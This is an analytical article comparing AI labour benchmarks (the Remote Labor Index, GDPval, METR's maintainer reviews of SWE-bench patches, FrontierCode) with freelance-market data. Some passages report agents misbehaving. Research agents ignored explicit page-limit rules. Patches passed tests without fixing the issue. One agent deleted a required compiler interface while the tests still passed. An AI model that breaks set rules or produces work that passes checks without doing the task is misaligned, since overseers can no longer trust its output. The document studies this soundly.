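Better AI work is harder for people to judge too. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time at launch, when almost everything failed, and the Center for AI Safety gives no agreement figure for the new deliverables. A new figure would be more informative, because high agreement could no longer come mostly from chance. Two people who each passed a random 15.8% of the work would agree only 73% of the time.

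### Longer projects were not harder for AI

The index records how long each professional took, so the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate the models' time horizons on freelance work. It grouped the projects by human completion time and compared the models' success rates across groups. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, so the usual horizon curve fitted the data poorly.

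In METR's formula for this curve, k sets how steeply success falls with length. If success barely changes, k is close to zero and the 50% horizon h becomes meaningless. For an agent that succeeds on 15.8% of projects of the median length, 11.5 hours, the formula gives these horizons:

| Steepness k | Calculated 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.1 | 2 thousandths of a second |
| −0.1 | 24,000 years |

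A negative k means that success rises with project length, so h is no longer a limit on what the agent can do. A tiny change in k, which could easily come from a few lucky projects, moves h from a fraction of a second to thousands of years.

The pattern is probably flat because the index mixes very different kinds of work. Current agents can't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, though these tasks may take a professional little time. They can finish some digital art and programming tasks in minutes that would take a person hours.

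Longer projects can still be harder within each kind of work. For example, an agent might complete 10% of one-hour music transcriptions and 5% of ten-hour ones, and 40% of ten-hour coding jobs and 20% of hundred-hour ones. If the ten-hour projects are half music and half coding, its overall success rate is 10% at one hour, 22.5% at ten hours and 20% at a hundred. The overall rate is higher for the longer projects because more of them are coding jobs, even though success halves within each kind of work when projects get ten times longer.

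There are also few successes to analyse. About 200 projects have completion times, enough for five groups of 40. Six successes in one group would give a success rate of 15%, with an interval from about 7% to 29%. That much uncertainty could hide a gentle decline, but a steep drop from near-certain success to near-certain failure would be hard to miss.

Length does predict difficulty for software tasks, so the result doesn't undermine time horizons there. But a one-week horizon on METR's tasks is no reason to expect an agent to complete most week-long freelance projects, or even most one-hour ones. The Center for AI Safety thinks the pattern may change as models improve, and for now reports the automation rate as its main measure.

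### From automated projects to lost work

The share of work that freelancers lose could be higher or lower than the 15.8% automation rate. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists several reasons why an occupation can survive when AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, someone may have to be accountable for the result, or lower costs may increase demand. Losses could also exceed the automation rate, because clients can stop hiring freelancers well before an agent can complete whole projects to a professional standard.

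Demand for some freelance work seems to have fallen after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Posts for freelance jobs exposed to automation fell by 21% in the following eight months, according to a study in *Management Science* cited by La Nación's *Nueva paradoja de la IA*. More than two years later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index could complete only 2.5% of projects.

Clients could also save money by writing a text themselves with a chatbot, or by accepting a plain logo that an evaluator would have failed. The index also leaves out content writing, one of the categories where demand has since fallen most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites counts by the data company Vollna of over 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025. Posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in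 translation.

Upwork has said that AI mainly affects contracts of $500 or less, and most projects in the index are that small. In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts on Upwork fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all posts. The sharp rise in the best automation rate over the same months may not explain these falls, because the agents' new scores came out only in the middle of the year and a fall across the whole platform may have other causes.

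One cause is that fewer clients are finding Upwork. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that changes to Google search have reduced referrals to the platform. Upwork lowered its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, assuming more AI-related automation and no recovery in the labour market. Counts of posts can't separate these effects.

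*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) makes a more careful comparison, using data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. It mainly examines whether clients still choose freelancers for their education, experience and reputation, or increasingly choose by price.

Siddiq and Zhang first converted the text of each profile into numbers that represent its meaning. They then used a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get per quarter from these numbers, the freelancer's ratings and the posted hourly rate. They used Shapley values to measure how much each piece of information contributed to each prediction. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how these measures changed after ChatGPT's release in job categories with more and less exposure to AI.

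In the most exposed categories, the importance of education, experience, reputation and self-presentation fell by about 7.8% relative to a category with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. Clients also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. The effects were fairly small but grew over time. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), which gives more of the study's figures, demand in exposed categories fell by about 7%. Cheaper freelancers in the most exposed categories won 3.2% more contracts than expected over the whole period after ChatGPT, and 7.9% more from mid-2025.

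Siddiq and Zhang attribute the change to AI making freelancers' work more alike, so clients see less reason to pay for an expert. If so, AI could lower experts' incomes without completing any project alone. Another possibility is that profiles have become less informative because freelancers write them with AI. That can't easily explain the whole change, since SmarterArticles reports similar declines for self-presentation (2.8%), credentials (2.4%) and reputation (2.9%), and freelancers can't easily use a chatbot to improve their ratings from past clients.

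This is better causal evidence than a falling count of posts, because problems that affect all of Upwork, such as fewer visitors from Google, should largely cancel out. It still depends on the assumption that exposed and unexposed categories would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT. If writing work had boomed during the pandemic and then returned to normal, for example, the drop could look like an effect of AI.

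The 7% fall is also hard to interpret because the sample includes only people who had a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026. If many writers closed their accounts, the true fall was larger. But the sample also leaves out newcomers, who may have won some of the lost contracts, so total demand may have fallen less. Profiles and hourly rates come from the 2026 snapshot, though Siddiq and Zhang found that rates change little over time.

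Demand has grown in other areas. Upwork (2026) reports that new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Together, these figures imply that total earnings rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients with large projects may be more likely to ask for AI skills, so this doesn't show that AI makes projects bigger. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since OpenAI sells AI tools and Upwork earns money from freelance contracts.

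Average budgets can rise even when there is less work. On the Polish platform Useme, the number of copywriting contracts fell by 12% in a year while their median value rose by over 22%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu*. The median rises when clients stop paying for the cheapest jobs, even if nobody earns more. Video contracts on Useme grew by more than two thirds over the same period, partly because AI speeds up editing.

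Poor AI work also creates jobs for people who can repair it. La Nación, citing The Guardian, reports that Freelancer.com posts with phrases such as "AI error" rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760 worldwide. One graphic designer in Spain earned 60% to 70% of her income from such repairs by 2025. They paid badly, and some of the designs had so many errors that she had to start from scratch.

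## GDPval: professional tasks judged by experts

In September 2025, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI models were close to matching experienced professionals on its tasks. It compared the work of seven models with that of people in 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, registered nurses and film editors. The Remote Labor Index, which appeared a month later and used different tasks, reported a best score of 2.5%.

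### From occupations to tasks

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP). The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages (four in retail). They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks could be done on a computer. To decide this, they had GPT-4o label every task listed for an occupation in the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, and gave more weight to frequent and important tasks. Some jobs that meet this threshold, such as nursing and supervising police officers, still involve a lot of physical or personal work.

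Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants for this role. Each task includes a request and the professional's own deliverable, and about two thirds also include reference files. Other experts reviewed each task about five times, and the writer revised it along the way. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the launch results come from a public subset of 220, five for each occupation.

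The model receives the request and reference files and must produce finished work, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. It can't ask questions or revise its work after feedback. GDPval tasks also start after someone has decided what to produce. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding whether a brief is the right approach.

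### The win-or-tie rate

An expert from the same occupation grades the work without being told who or what produced it. The expert reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more deliverables, which takes over an hour per comparison on average. The main score is

win-or-tie rate = (comparisons the model wins + ties) / all comparisons with the professional

The grading isn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

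A win-or-tie rate of 50% also indicates slightly worse than equal performance. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and have a win-or-tie rate of 55%.

Matching or beating experts on half of GDPval's tasks does not mean that a model can do half of an occupation. Suppose a nurse works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them on care plans and reports. If a model's version is at least as good as the nurse's for half of that work, it covers five hours, or 12.5% of the week. The nurse doesn't know in advance which half is good, so someone has to check all of it. In GDPval, checking takes about 27% as long as doing the task, which would be 2.7 hours here. Rewriting the other half takes five hours, so the nurse saves 2.3 hours, less than 6% of the week.

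The tasks are also a small sample of each job. The public set covers 208 (14%) of the 1,470 O*NET tasks the researchers counted. It leaves out work that depends on talking to people or on unwritten knowledge.

### Scores since launch

Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, with 47.6%. The researchers ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, all from the same 220 tasks. Counting each task as one observation gives a rough 95% interval from 41% to 54%, so Claude's true rate could be above or below 50%. OpenAI built the benchmark but ranked a competitor first, which is some reassurance about bias.

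The most recent win-or-tie rates come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5:

| Model | Win-or-tie rate | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | September 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | April 2026 |

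Only the first figure, 47.6%, clearly comes from expert grading. The April announcement of the 84.9% figure doesn't specify whether experts or an automated grader compared the work. Developers can also train models to do well on these tasks, since the requests and reference files are public. OpenAI found at launch that such training could raise the score of an experimental GPT-5. The rise is large enough that models have very probably improved a lot at this kind of work, but the 84.9% figure is weaker evidence than the 47.6% figure.

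The choice of grader matters because OpenAI's automated grader is only moderately reliable. Patwardhan and colleagues scored agreement between two verdicts as 100% if they matched, 50% if only one was a tie, and 0% if one favoured the model and the other the professional. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the automated grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts. Two graders flipping coins would average 50%, so even experts often disagree about which version is better.

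The small gap between the grader's 65.7% and the human experts' 70.8% is an average over strong and weak models. Agreement is higher for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output. Developers most need accurate scores for these more capable models. Agreement on single comparisons also doesn't show whether the overall rate is too high, as it was with the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index.

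In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported an Elo rating from GDPval-AA v2 instead of the win-or-tie rate. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, adapted this version from OpenAI's public tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 points, Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. The table has no rating for a human professional, so these scores can't be used to compare the models with people.

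GDPval-AA scores and win-or-tie rates against professionals don't convert neatly into each other either. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 531 points on GDPval-AA, which by the Elo formula means a 96% chance of winning a direct comparison. Their win-or-tie rates would suggest about 73%. Newer models don't always rank higher. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra took 24 steps per task compared with Sol's 45.

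### Time and cost with a human reviewer

OpenAI's launch post said that models complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It added that this counts only the model's running time and fees. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what happens if an expert tries the model once, checks the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

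GDPval tasks take an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's output takes 109. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and wins 39% of comparisons with the expert's work. If the expert reviews each output and redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. This saves only 11% of the time, even though GPT-5 is about 90 times as fast as the expert.

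The researchers also calculated the time if the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough:

| Model | Win rate | Time with one attempt | Time with repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15% more | About 120% more |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2% less | 6% less |
| o3 | 35.2% | 7% less | 22% less |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 11% less | 28% less |

Costs follow the same pattern: GPT-5 saves 15% with one attempt and 39% with repeated attempts. Review is so slow that a model has to win about 28% of comparisons before it saves any time. If the other numbers stayed the same, the formula would give a time saving of about 57% with one attempt at GPT-5.5's reported 84.9%. But review might take longer, because a subtle error in good work can be harder to find.

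Nobody timed an expert working this way, so the estimated savings depend on assumptions, some of which make AI look worse than it is. The formula assumes that an expert who rejects the model's version starts again from nothing, although in practice much of it might be usable. It also leaves out the checking of the human's work and assumes that this work is always good.

Other assumptions favour AI. The estimates assume that the expert recognizes every bad result, and the review times come from graders who could compare the AI's work with a professional's version, which a real user wouldn't have. The figures for repeated attempts match a calculation in which GPT-5 has a 39% chance of success on every task and every try. If it instead always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed on the rest, extra attempts would only waste time. The researchers reply that experts would improve their instructions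 after each failure. This is true for some tasks, but they didn't test how much it helps.

The formula also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. These catastrophic results made up nearly 2% of everything GPT-5 delivered. In medicine or law, one such error could cost more than the model saves on many other tasks.

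### Why the Remote Labor Index gave such different results

GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons on GDPval but succeeded on 1.7% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. The gap persisted with GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.25% on the Remote Labor Index. Each gap is between two scores for the same model, so it must come from the tasks, the setup or the grading.

| | GDPval (public set) | Remote Labor Index |
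| --- | --- | --- |
| Human time, median | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Human time, average | 9.5 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Value, median | $175, calculated from wages | $200, usually the price paid |
| Typical files | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, drawings, audio |
| Software | No tasks that need proprietary tools | Often 3D, video or design programs |
| Brief | Full context in the request | Complete brief and input files |
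| Graders | Experts in the occupation, blind | Trained evaluators who know which version is human |
| Standard | At least as good as the professional's | At least as good, and acceptable to a client |

Task length doesn't seem to be the main reason agents did worse on the index than on GDPval. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the two sets overlap a good deal in length, since a quarter of GDPval's public tasks take ten hours or more and half of the index's projects take less than 11.5 hours. If length were the main reason, agents should have completed many of the shorter freelance projects, yet their success rate on the index didn't fall with length.

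There is also evidence that a complete brief helps. In one experiment, the researchers shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what it needed, so GDPval scores would be lower for the vague requests people often get at work. Complete briefs explain less of the difference between GDPval scores and the index, because Mazeika and colleagues also rejected projects without one.

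A lower **acceptance standard** in GDPval is unlikely to explain the difference between its scores and the index's. The index requires work to satisfy a client, but GDPval's standard may be harder to meet because a usable deliverable still loses if the professional's is better. In the second review of GPT-5's losing work, experts judged only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest was acceptable but not as good as the human version, and in 23% of cases the second expert preferred the model's. If all of its winning work was usable too, about 82% of what GPT-5 delivered was usable.

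Blind grading might explain a little of the difference. The index's evaluators know which deliverable came from AI and could be biased against it, but such bias can't account for all the incomplete or unusable deliverables.

The remaining explanation, that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work, has the best evidence. Mazeika and colleagues, who built the Remote Labor Index, describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their index has few such tasks, but agents did comparatively well on those too.

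File type alone is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain text, but 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. Slides aren't necessarily easier than text, because different occupations produce different files. But the results show that models could already compete with professionals on formatted documents, which they can build by writing code. A 3D model or an animation needs more visual judgment than these documents do.

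Models had trouble with the appearance of their files in GDPval too. Over half of the PDFs GPT-5 made contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to turn its files into images and inspect them, it did so in 97% of cases instead of 15%. The squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Inspection helped less with PowerPoint files, where serious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%.

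The same seems to be true of professional software. GPT-5.5 had access to such programs on the index and still failed most projects, so most of the remaining difficulty must lie in the work itself. In June 2026, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI gave Dunham (2026) the example of an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for. Dunham's article, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, presents the index as a new Scale AI benchmark. The article's figure of under 5% is the index's score from before the mid-2026 results, not a separate finding about professional work.

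## Agent work that passes tests but fails review

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use different tasks, tools and graders, so comparing their scores can't show how much the grading alone matters. A better way to measure that is to grade the same work by two methods. If a patch (a set of changes to code) passes the tests but a maintainer would reject it, the task, model and setup are the same for both verdicts, and only the grading differs.

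### METR's regrading of 18 issues

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two repositories in the developer trial, 15 from stdlib and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library. The issues had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent attempted each issue without seeing the tests from the human pull request, and METR then ran those tests on its code. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

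The agent passed all the tests 38% of the time, with an interval from 19% to 57%. METR then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand, leaving out three for lack of time. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was fit to merge as submitted. Every patch had at least three of the five kinds of problem that METR looked for:

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
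| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The agent's function worked just like the one a person had written. But the agent didn't use an existing function that counts such characters, added checks that the project didn't need, and didn't provide adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to get the work ready to merge.

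METR estimated that repairs would take an average of 26 minutes per patch for those that had passed the tests and 42 minutes per patch across all 15. This implies an average of about 48 minutes for those that had failed, a little over 20 minutes more than for those that had passed.

The reviewers accepted none of the four patches that passed the tests, but with so few patches, the true acceptance rate for such patches could be as high as about 60%. The reviewers were also METR staff, who may judge differently from the people who run these projects.

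### Maintainers review SWE-bench patches

METR addressed both problems in 2026. Four active maintainers of Python projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. About 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they would when reviewing any contribution, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

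METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Standards may have changed since then, and the reviewers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, but many of the rejections probably reflect disagreement about what is good enough. When maintainers reject an agent's patch, the agent may therefore not be at fault.

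METR reports average scores by model, from which one can roughly calculate how the patches that passed the tests fared:

| | Agent patches that passed the tests | Human patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | About 40% | 68% |
| At least 80% of the way to acceptable | Nearly 60% | About 85% |

To adjust for noisy reviewing, METR divides the agents' acceptance rate (40%) by the human rate (68%), which gives 59%. By this measure, about four in ten patches that passed the tests would fail review for reasons other than noise. METR describes this share as roughly half. The human rate is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error bars leave out that uncertainty. The interval around the human rate runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rejection rate could be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

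Four reviewers are also a small sample of maintainers. After the adjustment, test scores were higher than review scores by 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, according to METR. Pytest may have unusually high standards, or its one reviewer may be unusually strict. But the gap appears in all three projects, so it doesn't come from a single person.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed an ordinary bug. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse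 than that of the Anthropic models.

Tests can also be too strict. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This sample is too small to contradict OpenAI's audit, which found flaws in about 16% of the benchmark, but it suggests that tests reject valid fixes much less often than they pass patches they shouldn't.

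Time horizons depend heavily on the grader. On these issues, METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and eight minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough, because most SWE-bench issues are of similar length and the curve has to extend beyond the data.

It is much less clear whether the acceptance rate is improving more slowly than the test score. METR found a difference of 9.6 percentage points a year, but only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it included only models that led the field at their release. The blog Entropic Thoughts found that a flat line predicts the later acceptance rates better than a rising one, and concluded that language models hadn't become better programmers for over a year. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion. The newest of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now more than a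 year old, so the data can't show whether acceptance has risen since.

### Research that its original authors rejected

A research paper has no test suite, but some parts of research are easy to check, such as whether an experiment runs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents that manage those parts also produce research that experts would accept. They used the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. One paper was about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was about an alarm for when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

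An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, as well as computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering. It also surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand, nine expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

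The original authors then graded the manuscripts as conference reviewers. They gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1, both clear rejections. For the personality paper, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours and tested it on a few hand-picked traits. For the alarm paper, it tried several warning signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "proof by example".

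Two papers are very little evidence, and the reviewers had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. The research team also discloses that some core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Nobody graded a human paper under the same conditions, so there is no human baseline like the 68% for the maintainers' verdicts. Conference reviewing is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected on a second try.

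Still, scores of 1 and 2 from confident reviewers are far from borderline, and AI reviewers criticized many of the same weaknesses. The researchers also repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw similar failures, so the result probably isn't due to one model or a poor setup.

### The cost of repairs

A rejected patch can still be useful if it needs only a little work, and METR's estimates from 2025 seem to support this. If repairing the agent's patch takes 42 minutes and fixing the issue by hand takes 78, a maintainer saves time with AI if writing the prompt, waiting and reading the result take less than 36 minutes in total.

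Yet developers in the trial that supplied these issues took 19% longer with AI, using mostly the same generation of models. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the developers didn't usually hand a whole issue to the AI and then repair the result. But the repair estimates may also be too low. METR's staff could see what each patch was missing by comparing it with the finished human version, while a maintainer would have to work that out without one.

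Each defect may be quick to fix, but a patch is ready only when none are left. If better prompting halved the rate of each of the five problems found in the four patches that passed the tests, and the problems occurred independently, only about 13% of patches would be free of all five.

The maintainers' ratings in the 2026 study are better evidence, and they are mixed. If the maintainers rated every patch they accepted as at least 80% of the way there, then about three in ten of the rejected patches that had passed the tests were also that close, and the rest needed more substantial work.

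Some defects that tests miss could cause more trouble later than they do at review. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of longer software projects, describes an agent that deleted a part of a compiler's internal interface that the specification required. The tests still passed because other code happened to catch the resulting error, but later features would have needed the missing part. This is a hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how common such damage is.

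### What the prompts asked for

The agents may have submitted unfinished work partly because they weren't asked to do more. The task in SWE-bench, as Epoch AI describes it, is to write a patch that solves the issue, and it includes no instructions about the project's style. METR allowed for some of this in 2026 by removing leftover debugging files from the patches and telling maintainers to ignore missing tests. It thinks better prompts could fix many of the remaining quality problems.

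The 2025 prompt was more demanding. It told the agent to run the project's style checks, test its solution and reread its changes before submitting. Three of the four patches that passed the tests still had formatting, style-check or type errors. But the prompt didn't mention documentation, so the missing documentation is weaker evidence about the agent's ability.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present a newer benchmark that gives agents each project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style from the start. They worked with maintainers of 36 open-source repositories to write its 150 tasks. The maintainers also decided which faults should block a merge. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, and other patches get partial or full credit depending on their quality. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, averaging 51.8% on all tasks and 13.4% on the hardest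 50.

In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same today, but if somebody later changes where warnings go, only the first line will move. The maintainer counted this as a reason to block the merge.

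So written guidelines don't remove the problem, at least for that model. The scores don't show how much the guidelines help, because the study has no comparison without them, and some of the zeros come from code that doesn't work. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent. An AI model also grades the work on some of the criteria, and AI graders passed a lot of bad work in the Remote Labor Index.

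The research agents also broke explicit rules. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them from the conference. Each agent had a credit for the best available AI reviewing tool, but only one used it. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses to the length of the projects, because the agents acknowledged the rules early on but followed them less and less.

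### Feedback and revision

The comparison between human and agent patches in METR's 2026 study is unfair to the agents, because only the human patches had already been through comments and revision.

The research agents did get feedback, but only from AI reviewers. One agent went through ten rounds of review and revision. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the points that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better design. However, the AI reviews listed serious flaws next to trivial ones, and an expert who said which flaw mattered most might have got a better response. Comments on code are also often easier to act on, since "use the existing function" requires less rethinking than "your data can't answer this question".

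Maintainers accept a good deal of agent code in real projects, where contributors can revise their work. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that they merged 73.5% of agents' pull requests to reorganize existing code. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that projects merged 57% of agents' pull requests meant to make programs faster, compared with 65% of human ones. People choose which agent work to submit, so these rates should be higher than for a set of benchmark tasks.

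Review is also often less careful in practice than in METR's study. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*, the median time to merge an agent's pull request was under two minutes, which is too short to check much. The median for human pull requests was more than two and a half hours. Many of the merged Python changes also introduced new style-check warnings.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested whether 30 merged agent changes made programs faster. Eighteen met the study's standard, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so a reviewer couldn't have used those tests to tell whether the change worked.

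## Helping a person versus working alone: what each kind of study shows

METR's developer trials measure how much AI helps a person, while the Remote Labor Index measures what an agent can do alone, so results from one aren't a reliable guide to the other. A tool that slows experts down may still be able to do their work by itself, and an agent that completes 16% of projects doesn't necessarily save a person 16% of the time.

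### The studies side by side

In this table, "worse" means that the design probably makes AI look less useful or capable than it is, and "better" means the opposite.

| Study | Question | Unit | Outcome | Comparison | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's early-2025 trial | Do experts finish their own tasks sooner if they may use AI? | 246 tasks, randomized | Time per task | Same developers, AI not allowed | Worse: some suitable tasks withheld, some overuse of AI |
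| METR's late-2025 trial | The same | Over 800 tasks, randomized | Time per task | Same developers, AI not allowed | Worse: keen AI users and suitable tasks missing |
| Copilot trials at three companies | Does access to AI raise output? | 4,867 developers, randomized | Pull requests per week | Developers without access | Better: trivial changes count too |
| He and colleagues' company records | Does using AI raise output? | 802 developers, not randomized | Pull requests per month | Own past and colleagues | Better: busy developers may use AI more |
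| SWE-Lancer | Can AI do a company's paid software jobs alone? | 1,488 jobs, sampled | Tests passed or correct choice | No separate human score | Better: tests miss poor code |
| Remote Labor Index | Can AI deliver a freelance project alone? | 240 projects, sampled | Acceptable to a client | Professional's deliverable | Worse: no questions to the client, no writing jobs |
| GDPval | Can AI match a professional on a single task? | 220 public tasks, sampled | Wins and ties | Professional's deliverable | Better: complete instructions, no conversations |
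| METR's maintainer review | Would a project accept code that passes the tests? | 296 patches, sampled | Maintainer's verdict | 47 merged human patches | Worse: no chance to revise |
| *UpBench* | Does expert feedback help an agent finish a job? | 322 simple jobs, sampled | All required criteria met | Same agent before feedback | Better: a second try may help by itself |

The directions in the last column are judgments, and most of the designs also have sources of error in the opposite direction, such as the lack of client contact in SWE-Lancer.

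METR's trials compare a person's time with and without AI, so a very fast expert makes AI look less useful. The Remote Labor Index instead compares an agent's finished work with a professional's, so the agent gets the same score whether the professional took two hours or 20.

### A simple model of delegation

A simplified version of the GDPval researchers' formula shows how success rates and time savings are related. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes without AI. Prompting an agent and checking its work costs c minutes of the person's time, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person delegates the task and redoes it by hand after a failure, the expected time is

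c + (1 − p) × T

This is less than T only if p is greater than c/T.

Whether delegating a task to an agent saves time depends on how long prompting and checking take, as well as on the agent's success rate. For example, an agent might succeed 16% of the time, about the best rate on the Remote Labor Index, on a task that takes a person 120 minutes. If prompting and checking take 30 minutes, and the person does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, delegation takes 131 minutes on average, 11 more than doing the task by hand from the start. If prompting and checking take 10 minutes, the average is 111 minutes, a saving of nine.

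Even an agent that always succeeds saves no time if prompting it and checking its work take as long as doing the task without it. This is most likely when experts work on code they know well.

A measured change in time isn't enough to determine the success rate either. If delegation takes 19% more time, then p equals c/T minus 0.19. The agent's success rate is then 6% if prompting and checking take 25% of the unaided time, and 61% if they take 80%. These aren't estimates for METR's first trial, because the developers in it didn't usually hand over whole issues.

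An agent with a low success rate is more useful on long projects than on short ones. The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours. If the professional spent an hour prompting the agent and checking its work, a success rate of 15.8% would reduce the expected time by 7%. That assumes an hour is enough to recognize bad work, which is doubtful for a 3D model with a hidden flaw, for example.

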